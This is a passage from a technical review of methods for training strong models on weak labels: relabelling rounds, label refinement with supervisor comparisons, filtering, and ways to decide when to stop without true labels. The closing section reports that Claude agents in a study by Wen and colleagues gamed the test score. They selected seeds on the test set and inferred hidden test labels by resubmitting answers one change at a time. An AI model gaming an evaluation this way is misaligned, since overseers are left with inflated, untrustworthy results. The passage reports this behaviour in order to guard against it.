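Three of the five methods never replace a weak label with a student's prediction, and all three did better than Epiplexity. The simplest, the curriculum, only changes the order in which the student sees the weak labels. So large gains on this task didn't require relabelling, although the differences between scores are weak evidence because the scores were tuned on the same test set.

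The Overlap Density result is also surprising given EleutherAI's experiments. Both used probes and nearest neighbours on the strong model's activations to find bad labels. EleutherAI dropped the worst 10% and saw no benefit, whereas the agents' method dropped half. The models and tasks also differed, so the size of the cut may not explain the different results.

### Asking the supervisor to compare

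A weak supervisor that can't write a good answer may still recognise the better of two. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use such comparisons to decide which labels to replace. Each round of iterative label refinement, or ILR, has five steps:

1. Split the training data in half and train a copy of the strong model on each half.
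2. Have each copy write new answers for the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the weak supervisor to compare each new answer with the current one.
4. Replace the current answer where the supervisor prefers the new one. Replace at most 15% of all answers per round, starting with those about which the supervisor is most confident.
5. Train a fresh copy of the strong model on the whole updated dataset.

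Apart from the comparisons and the limit, this is strong-to-strong training with out-of-fold labels.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. Models with 2 or 7 billion parameters supervised models with 7 or 70 billion. A second version of the small supervisor learned to tell true answers from poor ones written by partly trained copies of the supervisor, and then made the comparisons.

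The obvious alternative is to train the student directly on the supervisor's preferences. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this by making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. Here are accuracies on GSM8K with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
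| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with answers from half-data models | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| DPO comparing new answers with current labels | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The methods in the last two rows use parts of ILR but still decline, so neither the half-data models nor the choice of answers to compare explains ILR's advantage. Three versions of DPO designed for noisy preferences also finished below 36%. Ye and colleagues argue that DPO must stay close to the first student to avoid exploiting errors in the comparisons, but then it can't unlearn what that student learned from the weak labels. ILR starts again from the pretrained model, so it can move much further from that student.

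The most important ablation for strong-to-strong training removes the supervisor's comparisons. When the researchers replaced the same share of labels in each round without asking the supervisor, performance fell on all the tasks, even though each new label came from a model that had not trained on that item. The gain came from the comparisons, in which the supervisor chose among alternatives that relabelling supplied.

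It is less clear why the comparisons matter so much. Let u be the share of items on which only the new answer is right, v the share on which only the old one is right, and a the probability that the supervisor picks the right one. Ignoring the 15% limit, a round changes the accuracy of the labels by

with comparisons: a × u − (1 − a) × v

without comparisons: u − v

If u is 20%, v is 10% and a is 0.6, using comparisons raises label accuracy by 8 points, while replacing every label raises it by 10. Comparisons do better only if a exceeds u/(u + v), which is two thirds here. Ye and colleagues found that students were more accurate than their supervisors on unseen questions, so replacing labels without comparisons may well have improved the labels while making the student worse. Zhou and colleagues saw this happen when they retrained on written answers. A supervisor's preferences might help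 partly because they keep most of the data in the supervisor's own words.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small model with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions, and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds with Llama 3 70B, ILR improved the student more than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o.

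Workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of questions, but they chose fewer of its answers in the second round. The method may therefore slow down as the answers approach the limit of what the supervisor can judge. The results most resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the task was probably too easy to show what happens at that limit.

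### Filtering with true labels from elsewhere

A researcher can also keep the relabelling but discard the labels that look wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with trust functions, which use a small neural network to estimate the probability that an answer is right from the teacher's internal activations at the answer's last token. They train the network on questions with known answers, use it to score the teacher's labels for other questions, and train the student on the highest-scoring labels.

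In some of their experiments, the student was a copy of its own teacher, which makes them a useful test of relabelling on new inputs. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Task and model | Teacher | Copy trained on unfiltered labels | Copy trained on filtered labels | Copy trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
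| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-1B | 28.5 | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B | 6.9 | 10.6 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

The copies improved on their teachers in every row, even without the filter. In four of the five rows, relabelling added more than the filter did. These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but the teachers here had little training on the tasks. For knowledge and mathematics they were untuned models, and for chess they had been trained briefly on 10,000 puzzles. So much of the first gain may come from practice with the task format, which EleutherAI's first student already had.

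The researchers then built a chain on chess, in which each trained student became the teacher of a larger one, from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels, direct from the 0.6B teacher | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered labels, chained | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered labels, direct from the 0.6B teacher | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered labels, chained | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
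| True labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest student, chaining alone added one point, filtering alone added six, and the two together added about ten. So filtering accounted for most of the gain, and chaining helped more with filtering than without it. Part of chaining's contribution comes from using a bigger teacher, since filtered labels taken directly from an 8B teacher gave 46.1%.

Filtered labels beat true ones mainly because of which puzzles the filter keeps. The researchers replaced the wrong labels in the filtered set, just under 5% of it, with the true moves. The 14B student's accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%, but stayed well above the 39.9% for true labels on randomly chosen puzzles. The filter favours easier puzzles, but that doesn't fully explain the advantage, because unfiltered labels on equally easy puzzles helped the 1.7B and 4B students but did not help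 the larger two.

The filter needs true labels, however. For chess, they came from the same collection of puzzles, and the best trust function used 50,000 labels. The comparison in the table gives both students the same number of training examples but doesn't count the labels used to train the filter. A fairer comparison would include a student trained on those labels as well. For general knowledge, the filter learned from a different test with the same multiple-choice format and still worked well. A filter trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions was hardly better than chance, with a ROC AUC of 0.56. So the method suits a researcher who has true answers to similar, perhaps easier, questions.

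### Filtering by consistency

Other filters need no true labels. Consensus-based retraining keeps the items on which the given and predicted labels match, and a model's agreement with itself can serve the same purpose. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, use agreement in two stages:

1. The weak supervisor answers each mathematics problem ten times. If enough of the answers agree, the problem and its most common answer go into the training set. The strong model trains on this set.
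2. The trained student answers the discarded problems ten times each. Those with enough agreement join the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the combined data.

The second stage exists because the first discards hard problems. The strictest filter lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and cut the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student can relabel some of the discarded problems because it is now better than its supervisor.

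With Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B, accuracy on GSM8K was 75.2% after ordinary weak-to-strong training, 80.3% after the first stage and 81.5% after the second. Filtering the weak labels in the first stage therefore added about five points, and relabelling in the second added about one. On a harder set of 500 problems, the figures were 27.2%, 34.4% and 35.2%, so the model solved only four more problems after the second stage than after the first.

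An ablation shows that the relabelled problems also needed filtering. The first column gives the agreement that the researchers required in the first stage, and the others give accuracy on GSM8K:

| Agreement required | After the first stage | Filtered relabels added | All relabels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.99% | 80.89% | 78.31% |
| 60% | 80.07% | 81.50% | 78.84% |
| 70% | 80.28% | 81.19% | 80.28% |
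| 80% | 80.06% | 80.74% | 79.59% |

Each difference is small for a test of 1,319 questions, but filtered relabels always helped, while unfiltered ones never did. The only input from outside the student at this stage was the supervisor's most reliable answers, which stayed in the training set. This is some of the best evidence that relabelling by a strong student can help without true labels or new comparisons, provided it replaces only labels too doubtful to use.

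Shi and colleagues also ran a third pass with a pair of DeepSeek models. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.8% on GSM8K and from 21.8% to 22.4% on the harder set. Each gain came from the best of three thresholds, and accuracy stayed level or fell slightly with the other two. They say the best threshold varies considerably between tasks and that they have no automatic way to choose it.

### New images, noise and larger students

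The best-known success of repeated relabelling comes from image recognition and combined several of these remedies. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used it to label about 300 million other images and kept 81 million that it labelled with reasonable confidence. They then trained a larger network on ImageNet and the kept images together, used that network to relabel the other images, and repeated the process.

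Each teacher labelled clean images using its whole network, but its student trained on distorted images with parts of its network randomly switched off. This noise stops the student from simply copying the teacher, because the student has to give a shifted or recoloured photograph the label that the teacher gave to the original.

Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.1% and then to 88.4% over three rounds, but the rounds were not alike:

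| Round | Teacher | Student | Unlabelled images per labelled image in each batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-L2 | 14 | 87.6% |
| 2 | EfficientNet-L2 | EfficientNet-L2 | 14 | 88.1% |
| 3 | EfficientNet-L2 | EfficientNet-L2 | 28 | 88.4% |

The first round also switched to a larger network, EfficientNet-L2. Only the second round, which gained half a point, isolates the effect of better labels, because the student's size and the batches stayed the same. In the third round, the researchers also doubled the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in each batch, so we can't credit its 0.3-point gain to relabelling alone.

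The student didn't need to be larger than the teacher. When both had the same architecture, one round of self-training still gained about 0.8 points at every size from B0 to B7. Enlarging the network without self-training added only 0.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the full procedure. But every round also trained on true labels, which a researcher with only a weak supervisor wouldn't have. Xie and colleagues show that repeated relabelling can keep helping for three rounds when true labels are included, but leave open how well it would work without them.

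### Replacing old data or adding to it

Research on model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on generated data, raises the same question about old labels. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Curse of Recursion* that training on generated data makes models forget. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that researchers can avoid this by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing it.

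A small calculation shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each generation of a model estimates a single number by averaging a batch of data, and each new batch consists of random draws around the latest estimate. Let v be the variance that one batch adds. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after t generations the variance is

t × v

If each generation averages over all the batches so far, the latest batch has a weight of only 1/t, and the variance is

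v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

After ten generations, the variance is 10v with replacement and about 1.55v with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65v.

This result has limited relevance to strong-to-strong training. A loop that passes on predicted probabilities makes no random draws, so sampling error doesn't build up. Loops that pass on sampled text are more vulnerable, and Ye and colleagues suggest that model collapse may be why ILR failed without comparisons. Accumulating data also preserves the first batch, which here consists of the weak supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones.

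Accumulating data does not by itself make a model better. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier theoretical work shows how adding labelled data can limit the decline, but not how a model could keep improving. The paper aims to prove that a model can keep improving with little outside help.

### An outside checker

Amin and colleagues assume two sources of help. One is a checker that can always tell whether an answer is good. The other is a weak labeller that answers any set of questions put to it and gets at least a fraction β of them right, without knowing which. Each round then has four steps:

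1. The current model answers every question k times.
2. The checker looks for a good answer to each question, and one good answer per question goes into the training data.
3. The weak labeller answers the questions for which the model found none. Its answers also go into the training data, with a fixed total weight α.
4. The next model trains on everything accumulated so far.

The main theorem covers a model that can fit its training data perfectly. To make the model answer at least a share 1 − ε of the time correctly, with high probability, it is enough to run T rounds with

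T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

k ≥ (2 log T + log N)/β

where N is the number of questions. Suppose the labeller is right only 10% of the time, there are 10,000 questions, and the target is 95%. With α = ε = 0.05, 58 rounds and 174 answers per question are enough. A labeller that is right half as often needs about twice as many of each.

The proof works because the checker directs the labeller to the questions that the model can't yet answer. In each round, the labeller solves at least a fraction β of them, so at most a fraction 1 − β remain. Once a question has a good answer in the data, the next model gives that answer with reasonable probability. The checker finds it among the k samples and adds it to the data again each round, until it outweighs the earlier wrong answers.

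The outside labeller first supplies each good answer, and relabelling with the model's own checked answers then reinforces it. Neither α nor β can be zero, because the model would then never receive a good answer from outside. In their experiments, Amin and colleagues also found that it helped to focus scarce labelling effort on the hardest questions.

Several successful methods fit this scheme. STaR (2022) has a model write out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that reach the known correct answer, and fine-tunes the original model on them. ReST-EM, a later method, also returns to the base model in each round, as strong-to-strong training does, but it uses an outside signal to decide which answers to keep.

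The perfect checker is a much stronger assumption than the poor labeller. On a yes-or-no task, a perfect checker would be an answer key, because ruling out one answer leaves only the right one. The theorem is therefore most useful for tasks such as programming, where running tests is easier than writing the code, and has little bearing on the classification datasets that EleutherAI used.

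## Can one tell when to stop without true labels?

With a perfect checker, a researcher would also know when to stop, because they could count the good answers after each round and keep the model that gave the most. Plain strong-to-strong training has no checker, and its two main decisions are whether to start and when to stop. EleutherAI's condition for starting is a positive PGR on the training set, and the best round to stop at is the one with the most accurate student. A researcher needs true labels to calculate both PGR and accuracy.

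The weak labels and the students' predictions can't fully replace true labels in deciding when to stop. Suppose the supervisor and the latest student disagree about one type of question. Either could be right about all of these questions, and the inputs, labels and predictions would be the same. A rule that uses only those would stop at the same round in both cases, even if the best round differs. Any rule that works without true labels therefore needs an assumption about the mistakes, usually that they are random.

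### Checking against the weak labels

The easiest test is to hold out some weakly labeled items, as EleutherAI did for early stopping, and see which round's student agrees most with their labels.

This works if the supervisor's mistakes are random. On a yes-or-no task, let a be the student's accuracy on the held-back items and p the share of their weak labels that are wrong. The student agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so on average

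agreement = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = p + (1 − 2p)a

If p is below one half, the most accurate student also has the highest expected agreement, and the noise only makes the differences between students smaller. With p = 0.2, a student with 85% accuracy agrees with 71% of the labels on average, and one with 90% accuracy agrees with 74%.

If the mistakes follow a rule, students score higher on the test by learning it. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate. A student that copies it perfectly agrees with every label. A student that corrects half of the mistakes and makes no new ones is 90% accurate but agrees with only 90% of the labels, so the researcher would keep the copy. A real supervisor probably makes both random and rule-based mistakes, so a rise in agreement could mean either that the students make fewer random errors or that they have learned the supervisor's rule.

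### Confidence and agreement between answers

Another option is to monitor the model itself. In majority-vote training, where accuracy first rises and then falls, Shafayat and colleagues saw two measures jump as accuracy collapsed: the share of solutions that matched the majority answer and the KL divergence from the original model. A sudden jump in both is a useful warning, and a researcher who has saved earlier versions of the model can go back to one.

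However, agreement was also high in the same team's stable run on easy problems, so high agreement alone is not a warning. Uncertainty about the next token is not a clearer guide. In He and colleagues' experiments, it fell faster with majority votes than with true answers. But it must have been very high in Shafayat and colleagues' model after its collapse, because the model wrote almost random text.

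These alarms also suit a sudden collapse better than the gradual decline that theory predicts for repeated relabelling. A researcher might instead wait until the labels stop changing between rounds. The earlier example with three patterns shows what can go wrong:

| Number of fits | Squared change since the previous fit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
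| 4 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.067 |

The predictions change less with each fit, both before and after the best one, so the middle column can't be used to identify the fourth fit as the one to keep. A researcher who retrained until the labels stopped changing would go past the best fit.

### A small set of true labels

Shafayat and colleagues found that a few true labels were enough to avoid the collapse. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training where accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so it was close to its best when training stopped.

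So few problems were enough because the collapse was so large. Rounds of relabelling usually differ by much less. If a model's true accuracy is a and the researcher tests it on n random items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and 1 point with 1,600. If the researcher tests two rounds on separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large.

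Testing both rounds on the same items is much more precise. Most items are easy or hard for both students and have no effect on the difference. Only the items that exactly one student gets right matter. If the new student alone is right on a share b of the items and the old one alone on a share c, the difference in accuracy is b − c, with a standard error of

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose b is 4% and c is 2%, so the new student is 2 points better:

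| Number of items | Standard error of one accuracy | Of the difference, separate items | Of the difference, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,600 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |

With 1,600 shared items, the 2-point gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 items, it is slightly less than two standard errors.

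On a yes-or-no task, two students that give the same answer are both right or both wrong, so the researcher needs true labels only for the items where they disagree. In this example, that is 6% of the 1,600 items, or 96 labels.

The same shortcut can be used to check the starting condition. As long as the strong ceiling is more accurate than the supervisor, PGR on the training set is positive exactly when the student is right on more than half of the items where it disagrees with the weak label. This applies to PGR measured by accuracy. EleutherAI's version uses ROC AUC, which also depends on how the student ranks the other items. If an expert checks 100 random disagreements and finds the student right on 65, the result is three standard errors above half. But passing this test doesn't guarantee a better second student, as Zhou and colleagues' results showed.

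Finding the best round usually takes more labels than showing that relabelling helped at all. In an image experiment by Wu and colleagues, test error fell by 4.1 points and then rose by 1.4. If exactly one of any two of those networks was right on a fifth of the images, it would take about 500 labelled test images for the gain to reach two standard errors, and about 4,000 for the later loss to do so. Rounds that are hard to tell apart have similar accuracy, so choosing the wrong one loses little accuracy.

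Where the true labels should come from is a harder question. EleutherAI's researchers conclude that supervising a model more capable than people would require a validation signal more reliable than ordinary human judgement. Experts with plenty of time might provide one, but perhaps only for the easier items, and the best round for those may not be the best for the rest. Shafayat and colleagues found matching peaks, but all their test sets came from mathematics competitions, so their result doesn't settle whether the best round differs between easier and harder items.

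### Iterated generalised cross-validation

Wu and colleagues propose estimating the error after each round using only the original noisy labels. Their method extends generalised cross-validation, a standard way to estimate how well a regression will predict new data.

A model's error on its own training labels underestimates its error on new labels, because training pulls each prediction towards its label. Suppose that raising an item's label by 1 raises the model's prediction for that item by h. In linear regression, dividing the item's residual (the label minus the prediction) by 1 − h gives the residual it would have had if the model had been trained without it. Generalised cross-validation replaces each item's h with the average over all items.

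When every round uses new inputs, the original labels can affect later models only through the first one. Let g₀ be the first model and gₜ the model after t rounds. Let h be a label's average influence on g₀'s prediction for the same item, and hₜ its average influence on gₜ's prediction. The estimated error after t rounds is the average, over the original training items, of

[yᵢ − gₜ(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − g₀(xᵢ)) × hₜ/(1 − h)]²

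The difference yᵢ − gₜ(xᵢ) is the ordinary residual, and the rest of the bracket removes the label's influence on gₜ. In matrix form,

h = tr[X₀(X₀ᵀX₀ + nλI)⁻¹X₀ᵀ] / n

hₜ = tr[X₀Aₜ(X₀ᵀX₀ + nλI)⁻¹X₀ᵀ] / n

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, X₀ holds the n original inputs, λ is the penalty in the first fit, and Aₜ is the product of the projections from all later rounds. (The formula printed in the paper seems to lack a factor of 1/n. With that factor, it reduces to ordinary generalised cross-validation when t = 0, as it should.)

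For example, take an item with the label 1. The first model predicts 0.8 and the model after two rounds predicts 0.5, so on the training labels the first model looks better. But suppose h = 0.75 and h₂ = 0.2. The corrected residuals are

first model: 0.2/0.25 = 0.8

after two rounds: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2/0.25 = 0.66

The first model was close to the label mainly because it had trained on it, and without that help the later model does better.

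Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of rounds, the estimate converges to the true risk plus the variance of the label noise. Because the noise variance is the same for every round, the round with the lowest estimate should also have the lowest true risk. In their linear simulations, the estimate closely followed the U-shaped risk curve and was lowest where the risk was lowest. Researchers can also use the estimate to choose the penalty and the number of rounds together.

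The proof is for large datasets with more features than examples, and it assumes that:

- the true labels are a linear function of the inputs;
- the first labels add Gaussian noise that is independent of the inputs, and later rounds add none;
- the inputs are Gaussian and vary to some extent in every direction;
- each round draws new inputs, independent of all earlier ones.

Plain strong-to-strong training reuses its inputs, which violates the last assumption. Each item then affects every round directly as well as through the first model, so this correction no longer removes all of its influence. A fine-tuned language model also has no simple formula for hₜ, and when Wu and colleagues tested deep networks, they measured error on clean test labels instead of using this estimate.

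Systematic mistakes are a more basic problem. If the supervisor adds the same linear bias to every label, iterated generalised cross-validation treats the bias as part of the truth and estimates how well each round's model predicts the supervisor's labels. A held-back set of weak labels would measure the same thing directly. The method therefore saves the researcher from setting labels aside, but it can't show whether the model has learned the truth or the supervisor's mistakes.

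### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues measure how long a model lasts before it collapses by training it on majority votes and tracking its reward accuracy, the share of solutions that receive the same reward as they would under the true answer. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which this share falls below 1%. A model whose confident answers are mostly right should last longer, and should also benefit more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

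They tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly. The models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 after training for one pass over DAPO with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model solves a problem at least once in 256 tries with how often it solves it in one. Measuring it for all seven models took 1.19 billion generated tokens, while training them with true answers took 6.66 billion.

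The seven models are a small sample, and they fall into two distinct groups, one that collapsed by step 22 and one that lasted beyond step 100. A strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between the groups. He et al. also list the measure as needing no true answers. The training needs none, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the true one. Without true answers, a researcher would have to rely on a substitute, such as a jump in agreement.

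The Model Collapse Step could help a researcher choose a pretrained model, but it can't show that a particular round of relabelling is good. It describes how a starting model behaves under one training setup, and the best stopping point comes well before nearly every reward is wrong. It also depends too much on the settings to serve as a deadline for other runs. Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 20 steps when the researchers updated its weights after every problem, but lasted about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings they found.

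### Choosing the next teacher by its test score

Even a good set of true labels becomes less reliable if the researcher keeps using it to make choices. In an extreme case from Wen and colleagues' study of Claude agents, one agent repeatedly trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. The researchers point out that this turned the test set into a validation set.

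The effect can be large. Suppose ten seeds produce equally accurate models, and any two of them differ in correctness on 6% of 500 test items. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.2 points above its true accuracy through luck alone. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, that adds 0.12 to PGR.

Training the next generation on the winner's labels can make this worse. The new model tends to answer as its teacher does, so it may inherit some of the lucky answers on the test items, and the next selection adds more luck. Part of the gain may be real, because some seeds are better than others, but the researcher can't tell how much from the same test set.

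Limiting how often the agents could submit predictions for scoring suppressed this kind of behaviour only when the limits were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Some also worked out the true labels of the five test items they were least sure about, by changing one answer at a time and checking whether PGR went up.

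The usual remedy is to choose the round or seed using one set of true labels and measure the result on a separate set. Wen and colleagues also recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data. The method that scored highest on the original task worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. The methods' numerical settings could still be tuned for the new data, so these results may also be slightly optimistic.
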